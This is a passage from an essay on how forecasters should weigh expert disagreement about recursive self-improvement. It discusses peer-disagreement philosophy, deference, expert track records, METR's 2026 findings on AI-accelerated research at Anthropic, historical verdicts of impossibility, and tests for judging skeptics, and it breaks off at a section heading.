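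Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, but a novice who can't judge answers in the field seems unable to tell which past answers were right. He replies that a layperson can often check a statement later that she couldn't judge when it was made. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can also extend her trust from experts whose predictions came true to the people they trained or vouch for.

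Judging experts by their past predictions works better for some of the four claims than for others. Predictions about how much AI speeds up coding come due every year, and a layperson can often check them, but a prediction about claim 4 comes due only once, perhaps too late to help anyone choose between experts. Even an impressive record on claim 1 is therefore only indirect evidence about claim 4.

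Applying any of the five tests also takes some knowledge of the field. Someone who can't follow a debate won't know whether a reply answered the objection. So a forecaster who is new to AI should not let these tests move her likelihood ratios very far from 1.

### When the forecaster already has an opinion

A forecaster who has studied recursive self-improvement for a year has her own opinion, unlike Goldman's novice. When an expert contradicts it, she has to decide how much weight to give her own reasoning.

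Philosophers have mostly studied a simplified version of this question, in which the two people are *epistemic peers*. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) defines a peer as someone you would expect, before thinking about a question, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed about it. He defends the *equal weight view*, under which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own, even if you reasoned better this time.

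Elga's argument starts with two friends who watch a horse race. One is confident that horse A won, the other that horse B did, and neither had reason beforehand to think herself the better judge. Suppose the first friend is justified in being 70% confident that she is right, both now and each time they disagree about a later race. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude, without checking any official results, that she had been right in about seventy and was clearly the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, since she has only compared her opinions with her friend's and assumed that hers were right more often. He thinks the same reasoning applies when two people assess a body of evidence.

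Despite its name, the equal weight view can favour one side of a disagreement. It says that your probability of being right should equal the one you would have given beforehand, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you expected an adviser to be right in 80% of your disagreements, you should now give your own answer only a 20% chance of being right. If you know that she can't think straight in hot weather and the day turns out hot, you may favour your own answer. Elga takes another example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 and the other $280. The first may reasonably trust her own figure, because she would have expected beforehand that an answer that struck her as insane would be wrong.

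Under the requirement Christensen calls *independence*, a forecaster must judge an expert's reliability on a disputed question beforehand, setting aside the reasoning that led to her own answer. Suppose she finds I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion convincing and learns that David Thorstad rejects it. She may not conclude from his disagreement that he must have missed something. Her only ground for thinking so is that the argument is sound, which is the point in dispute, and Thorstad could dismiss her view in the same way.

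A forecaster may judge a skeptic by evidence that does not depend on who is right. If he misstates the argument he rejects, or relies on benchmark results from 2022, a neutral reader could see the fault without first deciding whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Suspicions of bias need more caution. According to a reviewer in The Philosopher, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that your impression that other people are biased may just as easily come from your tendency to overlook your own biases.

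One objection to the equal weight view is that it seems to stop anyone from holding a firm opinion on anything that intelligent people dispute. Elga replies that in messy disputes we rarely regard our opponents as peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even after Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong on the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann thinks Beth's record on those questions is bad enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

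This reply lets people keep firm opinions, but it has a serious drawback in tangled disputes like those about recursive self-improvement. A proponent who thinks Yann LeCun is wrong about language models can trust him less on claim 3 for that reason, and LeCun can discount the proponent's judgment in the same way. Each camp then treats the other as worse judges, and disagreement entrenches both. A partial remedy is to combine Elga's rule with Goldman's point about eclipses, and let related questions lower someone's standing only after events have settled them. Forecasters may then count a failed forecast about 2025 against a skeptic or a proponent, but they should not mark either down for a view about 2035 merely because it sounds wrong.

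Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects to equal weight for a different reason. Suppose a forecaster and an expert read the same studies, and one arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. Equal weight puts both at about 50% whether the studies really support 20% or 80%, so what the studies show no longer makes any difference. Under Kelly's *total evidence view*, the reasonable credence depends on the studies as well as on the two people's opinions of them. If the studies really support 20%, both people should end up below 50%.

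Kelly is right that evidence does not lose its force because two people disagree about it. But the forecaster and the expert cannot use this to decide whose figure is better, because each already believes that the studies support their own. In practice, Kelly's view is a reason to re-examine the studies before splitting the difference. If the forecaster finds that the expert counted one experiment twice, and he admits it when she shows him, she has a reason to favour her own figure that does not assume it was right.

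A stranger objection is that the equal weight view may undermine itself. Under this view, you should move toward a friend's opinion even after you have examined his reasons and found them unconvincing. Brian Weatherson observes that the view is itself a philosophical position. Many able philosophers reject it, so someone who gives their opinions equal weight must lose confidence in the view. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice here. He recommends moving toward others' opinions on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. The exception looks contrived, but a forecaster can accept it because her job is to predict AI, not to settle the theory of disagreement.

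### How far to defer

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends *epistemic modesty*, a stronger policy than Elga's. He argues that on almost every question, a person should base her credence on the balance of opinion among her peers and superiors, and give her own conviction no more weight than any one peer's.

He asks us to picture Adam and Beatrice, equally good judges, who have exchanged every argument about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still says 80% and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees, but knows the two judges are equally reliable, should say 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, the outsider would do better by taking the midpoint than by always leaning towards one judge. Adam and Beatrice know what the outsider knows, so they should say 60% as well. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves still impresses him,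 he counts the leaves twice, because his 80% already took them into account.

Lewis argues that amateurs should be wary of arguments that seem decisive to them. Many professional economists are undecided about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, so a student who is sure that it must after one economics course is probably missing something, since the economists took that course too. If she has found something new, she should predict what the experts would think after seeing it and adopt that view. Likewise, a forecaster who believes that one simple point refutes every skeptic of claim 3 should ask whether skeptics have already heard it. Someone who thinks that "nothing grows for ever" refutes every proponent should ask the same about proponents.

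Yudkowsky, who has written a book against this kind of modesty, thinks whole professions can get things wrong because of how they reward their members. An error that many individuals could see can survive if nobody gains by correcting it. An outsider who understands the incentives can sometimes tell where this has happened. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he judged, correctly in his view, to be far too tight. He also objects that a general rule of self-doubt ignores what a person knows about her own case. A dreamer may be unable to tell that she is dreaming, but it does not follow that someone who is awake should doubt that she is awake.

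Lewis's best reply is that showing the experts to be flawed does not show that you are better. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics as well, and the professionals still know more. Cranks almost always have a story about why the establishment ignores them. He also says that bold outsiders may be right more often than chance would predict, but are still wrong more often than right. He notes that Yudkowsky had taken his argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority.

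Yudkowsky's side also has a good reply, which is that modesty doesn't specify whom to defer to. This is a serious gap for recursive self-improvement, where the candidates include machine-learning researchers, company staff, economists who study growth, and superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, the two groups still disagreed widely after eight weeks. A forecaster who defers to "the experts" on that question must first choose which group counts as the experts, and that choice largely determines her answer. Lewis acknowledges the difficulty and advises little confidence in any answer where experts are hopelessly divided, but that advice doesn't settle whether a forecaster should write down 15% or 60%.

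He suggests separating the parts of a question that the experts know about from the parts they don't, which helps here. Astronomers once had reason to think space travel infeasible, because no explosive they knew of could provide the necessary acceleration. They were experts on the acceleration needed, but not on what explosives could achieve. A forecaster can divide recursive self-improvement in the same way. She has most reason to defer to people who build models about what current systems can do, which bears on claims 1 and 2. Whether research yields shrink as a field matures is partly a question for economists, and it bears on claim 3. For claim 4 there is no obvious profession to consult.

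Deference also causes problems for other people. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie would each independently say 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice first meets Adam halfway and reports 60%, a newcomer who averages the three public figures gets 60%, because that average counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis therefore recommends keeping two numbers, the credence your own reasoning supports and the one you hold after considering other people's views. The first is more useful to publish, and the second is usually the better guide to action. A forecaster who records both can also check, after a few dozen questions have resolved, whether departing from expert opinion has made her more or less accurate. She would learn more from this about her own right to disagree than from any general argument for or against modesty.

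### When the argument arrives

Once the forecaster learns why the expert doubts claim 3, the expert's opinion and argument are no longer separate pieces of evidence. Yudkowsky describes this as argument screening off authority. His example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. Once you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% whether or not it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

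He thinks expert opinion works in much the same way. The facts about the world give rise to arguments, and the arguments give rise to the expert's belief. When you know only the belief, you infer that there is probably a good argument behind it. When you have the argument and have assessed it fully, the belief adds nothing:

P(claim, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim, given the argument).

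The forecaster who moved from 50% to 33% when she heard of the expert's doubt now reads his argument, assesses it fully, and gives it a likelihood ratio of one quarter. She should apply that ratio to her original odds of 1 to 1, which gives 20%. If she applies it to the 33%, she counts the same evidence twice and gets 11%. If the argument turns out to be worthless, and he had no other reason for his doubt, she should go back to 50%, however eminent he is.

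Yudkowsky adds the condition that the listener must know enough to understand the technical argument. Arguments about recursive self-improvement often meet this condition only in part. Suppose a skeptic says that each generation of AI will take at least six months to train and test, and will be at most twice as capable as the one before. Then three years can bring at most a 64-fold gain. Anyone can check that six doublings make 64, so the skeptic's expertise doesn't matter for that step. But a forecaster who has never trained a model can't verify the six months or the doubling, so she still has to rely on someone's authority for those. The problem is harder when the evidence is confidential, as it often is inside AI companies.

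A listener can check every step of an argument and still not know what the speaker left out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a very high credence in fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and their supporters had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower takeoff. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to slow takeoff. A reader in 2005 could have followed the whole case for fast takeoff without knowing what was missing. Someone with wide knowledge of the field is more likely to have noticed, which is a reason to give that person's opinion some weight even after hearing their argument.

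The expert may also know things that he can't put into words. After thirty years of experiments, a researcher may sense that a result won't hold up at a larger scale without being able to say why. The facts then influence his belief in ways that his stated argument doesn't capture. Yudkowsky allows for this, and would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. In the running example, suppose the forecaster finds the expert's stated argument worthless, but thinks that an expert with such a poor argument would still doubt the claim with probability 0.5 if it were false and 0.4 if it were true. She should then settle at 44% rather than return all the way to 50%.

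The weight a forecaster gives to knowledge an expert hasn't put into words should depend on whether the expert has had a chance to acquire it. People develop reliable instincts where they make many judgments and soon learn which were wrong. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may have such instincts about the next run, and perhaps about how much of his own work an AI could take over. But nobody has watched an intelligence explosion, or an attempt at one that failed for lack of computing power. If a skeptic or a proponent says long experience makes him sure about claim 4, the forecaster should ask which experience he means.

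## How good is the experts' record, on AI and on what is impossible?

Machine-learning researchers, economists, forecasters and laboratory staff each know part of what recursive self-improvement involves, and a single question can require all of their knowledge. One example is whether AI will double the pace of progress at a leading company by the end of 2027. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether the next model will design useful experiments. An economist has a better idea of how much research speeds up when labour becomes plentiful but computing power does not. A forecaster can say how often comparable predictions came true on time, and an employee may know how fast the company is already progressing.

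Experts often make predictions that depend on matters outside their expertise. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was an authority on whether networks could learn to read scans, but had no special knowledge of radiologists' other work or how hospitals adopt new tools. A decade later, hospitals still employ many radiologists.

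### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of expert prediction is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their estimates were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders.

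The experts were also overconfident. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen. A listener who wanted *calibrated* probabilities, which match how often the forecast events happen, should have treated "practically no chance" as about one in seven.

The experts who explained most events with one big idea were less accurate than those who combined many small considerations, and the gap was widest for long-range forecasts in their own specialties. Famous experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, probably because journalists prefer guests with a bold, simple story. Both findings should worry a forecaster who learns about the AI debate from its most quoted participants, whether they think that every technology levels off or that every curve keeps rising.

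Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues identified a group of consistently accurate volunteers, the superforecasters, who stayed accurate in later years. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock has written that in his earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast around five years ahead, and most forecasts about claims 3 and 4 cover at least that long. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, noted that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, long-range questions or unprecedented events.

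### Forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity has since supplied some of that evidence. By the time of the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On all four of those about AI, the AI experts had given the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters had.

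| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

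The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence, and a combined ratio of 3 or 4 is more reasonable. A forecaster who had trusted both groups equally should now be about 75% or 80% confident in the experts' view.

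The experts' advantage on AI may not extend to other subjects. On climate technology, their forecasts were further from the truth than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which helps their forecasts when it advances quickly and hurts them when it stalls. Across all their questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

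Neither group's individual forecasters beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the extended trend. The Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about long-term risks, so accuracy about benchmarks is not yet a guide to whom to believe about claim 4. The Institute's standing panel of AI experts should eventually provide a longer record, but nobody can score its scenarios for 2030 until that year ends.

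Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research bear more directly on the four claims. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that at the start of April 2026, AI tools were worth as much to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. He reasoned that engineering is one part of research labour, that labour is one input to better algorithms alongside computing power for experiments, and that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. To illustrate with invented numbers, if faster engineering made algorithms improve 25% faster, and algorithms contributed 70% of progress, overall progress would be 17.5% faster.

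Seven months later METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these conclusions and says METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He contrasts METR's findings with Greenblatt's expectation, which he gives as 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

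Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low, but the comparison exaggerates the error. His post described April, before Anthropic announced its much stronger model Mythos, while METR described October. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 3 times or 1.3 times, and 1.3 would make Greenblatt about right. It thought causes other than AI had contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

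Greenblatt also deserves credit for saying what would change his mind. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that his median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers would move from about four years away to about 1.3 if he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic's technical staff as working four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely, and in the discussion under the piece he guessed that the true figure for Mythos was around 1.55. Ajeya Cotra has since calculated from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that researchers may be working about ten times as fast. She works at METR but not on that investigation, and her figure depends on a simple model of how labour and computing power combine. If the true speedup is even half her figure, it exceeds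 the fourfold one that Greenblatt said would change his forecast.

Some people who expected rapid progress missed too. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid progress, and according to Mowshowitz he had given only about 4% to an acceleration like the one that followed. The group's own posts show how this could happen, since its forecasts had moved towards the skeptics' view shortly before the evidence went against that view. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because its members now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The summer's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened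 the group's timelines only slightly.

One 4% forecast coming true doesn't show that Kokotajlo is badly calibrated. If he has published fifty forecasts at 4%, about two of them should come true, and people will talk about those two. But the acceleration did surprise someone who had every reason to expect it. Tom Davidson, who has long modelled intelligence explosions, was similarly surprised. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he admits that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He adds that the doubling rules out the strongest claims he has seen economists make about computing power as a constraint, though not milder ones.

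In this episode, employees of the companies have a better record than outside researchers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid acceleration for some time, and that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks people who changed their minds in November should ask why they had not believed the companies sooner. One reason for their doubt was an experiment in which AI users misjudged their own productivity.

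### Forecasts that were too high

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, and the developers themselves had predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

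The economists expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took 119, almost twice their estimate. Neither profession's expertise helped it predict the slowdown. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, so asking them would have misled the experts too.

Many people concluded from this trial that self-reported speed-ups are worth little. Anthropic's researchers said in February 2026 that the company's then-current model doubled their productivity, and later that Mythos quadrupled it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted the size of these effects, citing METR's finding. That was reasonable at the time, but the trial covered 16 people using early-2025 tools on large projects they had known for years, while Anthropic's staff were different people using much newer models.

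METR had already found signs that its result was going out of date. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it reported the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR called the data an unreliable guide to the real effect.

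The experiment ran into difficulty because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take him 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose he has one such job and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If he leaves out the long one, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thought its estimates probably understated the benefit. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers regardless of how they felt about working without AI.

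The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experts overestimated what AI did for experienced programmers that spring, but it was never strong evidence about researchers at an AI company in late 2026.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI that would automate coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by about the end of that year. Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would stretch to about 32, and the whole takeoff would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

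The grade depends on how one averages. When the group averaged individual predictions instead of categories, progress was at 75% of the scenario's pace by the mean and 84% by the median, though the group considered that a worse measure. The forecasters were also judging themselves, with some discretion over what to count, but they published a result that made them look too hasty. In November 2026, however, Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, calculated that one important measure, the acceleration due to AI, was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate was right.

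Others still consider the scenario much too fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which Naam published the same month, used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. It found that systems handled much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmarks implied, and that the gap had widened between June and October. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less, while METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right, since a company might improve its models twice as fast as before while its systems still failed at most long, messy jobs.

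Forecasts of AI progress have long tended to be too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who knew as much about it as anyone at the time, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was at least thirty years too early.

Forecasters should widen their ranges rather than apply a simple correction, such as doubling every skeptic's probability or adding five years to every proponent's date, because past forecasts have missed in both directions. They were too low on benchmarks and on the pace at Anthropic, and too high on programmers' productivity in early 2025 and on how long a task AI could handle. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, yet it could narrow its estimate of the *current* speed-up only to between 1.3 and 3. An outsider who gives a narrower range for next year is almost certainly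 too confident.

### Verdicts of impossibility

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke had good stories to support this claim, now known as his first law.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Every method he knew consumed far more energy than it produced. A proton that broke up a nucleus could release more energy than it had carried, but very few protons hit one. Within weeks the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of a chain reaction. If a reaction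 set off by one neutron released two, each of those could set off another reaction, and nobody would need to keep firing particles at the target. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the early 1900s, including in an article a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, that a practical flying machine was out of reach. His argument was partly geometric: if a machine doubles in every dimension, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so large machines are harder to lift than birds. The geometry is correct, but it rules out a flying machine only if engines stay too heavy for the power they deliver, and engines were improving quickly. Newcomb limited his conclusion to known materials, machinery and forces, though few people remember that.

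Other expert verdicts of impossibility have held up. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines, or for squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube with ruler and compass. In the 250 years since, nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine, and mathematicians have proved all three constructions impossible. The policy has saved the Academy's members a great deal of time, although inventors have no doubt called it closed-minded.

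Famous errors are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because no one collects stories about the Academy's correct rejections. Suppose scientists call 1,000 things impossible and 30 of them later happen. A writer collecting mistakes describes 20 of the 30, but mentions only two of the 970 that never happened. In the writer's sample, 91% of the verdicts are wrong, although the true figure is 3%. Tetlock's 15% comes from a fairer sample, because he recorded the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, but his experts were judging politics and economics rather than inventions. There is no comparable count for scientific verdicts. Isaac Asimov suggested an amendment to Clarke's law that fits the Academy's case. He wrote that if the public fervently embraces an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

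An expert's reasons for calling something impossible are a better guide than the expert's age. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Physicists have tested the law in countless settings, and a working machine would mean that all of those tests were wrong. Rutherford had no such law to support his verdict. He had reviewed the known methods and found that none would work, but there could be methods he had not thought of. Newcomb's case lies between the two. He combined a sound law with an untested assumption about engines, so his conclusion was only as reliable as that assumption.

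The Academy's verdict complicates this distinction. In 1775 physicists had not yet formulated the general law of conservation of energy, which dates from the 1840s, and nobody proved until 1837 that some angles cannot be trisected. The Academy had partial theory and a long series of failures by people who had tried hard. Repeated failure is stronger evidence when many capable people have tried many different approaches, and weaker when few have tried or when the tools are changing quickly, as engines were in 1903.

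A forecaster can ask anyone who calls an intelligence explosion impossible whether their reason would still hold for a method nobody has thought of yet. If a skeptic cites the minimum energy a computation requires, he is relying on physics, and the forecaster only needs to ask whether that limit is near enough to matter. If he says that no one has shown how a model could learn to choose good research problems, he is in Rutherford's position. He may well be right for a long time, but his argument supports assigning a low probability by a given date, not a probability of zero.

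Proponents sometimes overestimate how much these stories help their case. The experts' mistake about flight shows only that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible. Clarke's law also concerns only whether something is possible, not when it will happen.

### Who gains from which forecast

A laboratory that wants investors' money has an incentive to promise rapid progress, and so do employees who own shares. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR's report appeared while Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argues that people at Anthropic have isolated themselves in an institution with enormous financial reasons to believe rapid progress is inevitable.

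But companies can also gain from making progress look slow. An Anthropic policy defines thresholds for AI-driven acceleration, and crossing one invites scrutiny. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and said that the public report understated the acceleration under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who automatically discounted the company's claims as hype would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

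Where a claim was made can help forecasters decide how much weight to give it. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Executives can face legal penalties for misleading investors there, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, but not much more, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a filing in case one materialises.

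METR has an interest in staying on good terms with AI companies. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for evaluations, but it could not do this kind of work if companies stopped giving it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, though METR did secure the right to disclose that evidence had been removed.

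The people who forecast AI have interests too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as nearly all correct. The misses it lists include US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the game Diplomacy, both of which happened well before he expected. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, and another member of the team worked for an investment firm that had bought an early stake in Anthropic. The group's public standing also depends on short timelines. It went against that interest when it lengthened them in December 2025, which is better evidence that the group is sincere than that its forecasts are accurate.

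Skeptics can have just as much to lose. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to large language models, and he needs investors to believe that those models are a dead end. Other critics have books, newsletters and speaking invitations that depend on the view that the industry exaggerates. These interests don't make the skeptics wrong, just as owning shares in Anthropic doesn't make its engineers wrong, but they do give the skeptics a reason not to change their minds in public.

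Tetlock observed that experts defended failed forecasts by saying that they had almost come true, that only the timing was wrong, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. If someone predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027 and it doesn't happen, they can say that it is merely late. A skeptic who said in 2024 that AI would never contribute to real research can decide that whatever it now contributes is not real research. Either can do this indefinitely unless someone has written down the claim, the date and the probability beforehand.

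## How can a forecaster tell whether a skeptic has missed a key point?

If an expert rejects the case for an intelligence explosion but has overlooked an important part of it, his doubt is weak evidence against the case as its supporters make it. If he knows the whole case and has good reasons to think it is wrong, those reasons might lower a forecaster's credence a lot.

The forecaster can't find out which by asking whether the point he left out convinces her, because the independence requirement tells her to judge him without assuming that she is right. She needs questions that people on both sides could answer in the same way. Seven are useful:

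1. *Can the skeptic state the opposing argument so that its holders accept the statement?* Someone who can't may have rejected a different argument that merely resembles it.
2. *Which of the four claims does the objection concern?* A good reason to doubt claim 4 may leave claims 1 to 3 untouched.
3. *Would the objection also rule out something that has happened?* If it would, one of its steps is wrong, even if nobody has yet found which.
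4. *Does the skeptic give a rate, or only name an obstacle?* All progress meets obstacles. One that slows research by a tenth hardly affects a forecast, whereas one that slows it a hundredfold could decide it.
5. *Has the skeptic answered the best published reply?* A person who repeats an objection for years without mentioning the usual answer may never have read it.
6. *What would the objection have led someone to expect over the last few years?* An objection can sound plausible and still have a poor record.
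7. *What would change the skeptic's mind?* If no evidence could remove a doubt, evidence probably did not produce it.

### Can the skeptic pass for a proponent?

The question about stating the other side's argument comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2011 another economist, Paul Krugman, claimed that liberals could explain conservative ideas accurately but conservatives could not do the same for liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed an experiment in which he and five liberal academics would answer questions in a chat room for an hour, and liberal readers would then vote on which of the six was not a liberal. He called this the *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a person's.

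A forecaster could run a version of this on recursive self-improvement. She would ask a skeptic to write one page in favour of claim 3, mix it with four pages by proponents, and ask other proponents to pick out the skeptic's page. If they find it only about one time in five, they are doing no better than chance, and the skeptic has passed.

A skeptic's doubt should count for more if the skeptic passes the test. Suppose all experts reject claim 3 with probability 0.6 if it is false. If it is true, those who pass the test reject it with probability 0.3, and those who fail reject it with probability 0.55, since they are mostly reacting to something else. A forecaster who starts at 50% should drop to 33% after hearing a doubt from someone who passes, but only to 48% after hearing one from someone who fails. Her credence should not rise even in the second case, because a skeptic's misunderstanding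 is not evidence that the claim is true.

Most skeptics will never take such a test, so a forecaster usually has to look at how they describe the argument in print. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a loop in which AI improves itself, each version more efficiently than the last, until an intelligence explosion results, before it discusses the assumptions behind the loop. Most proponents would probably accept that description. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which is fair to Good. But he ties the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision. A proponent would object that writing code is only part of the work, since somebody or something must also choose the experiments and judge the results.

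A skeptic who can describe the argument in a way its proponents accept has shown that he understands it, but he may still be wrong to reject it. In the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their odds differed by a factor of about 200. It can also be hard to tell whether a skeptic has failed when proponents disagree among themselves. Some would accept a description of a takeoff that lasts three years, while anyone who shares Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff would say it left out the main point.

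### Chollet's case

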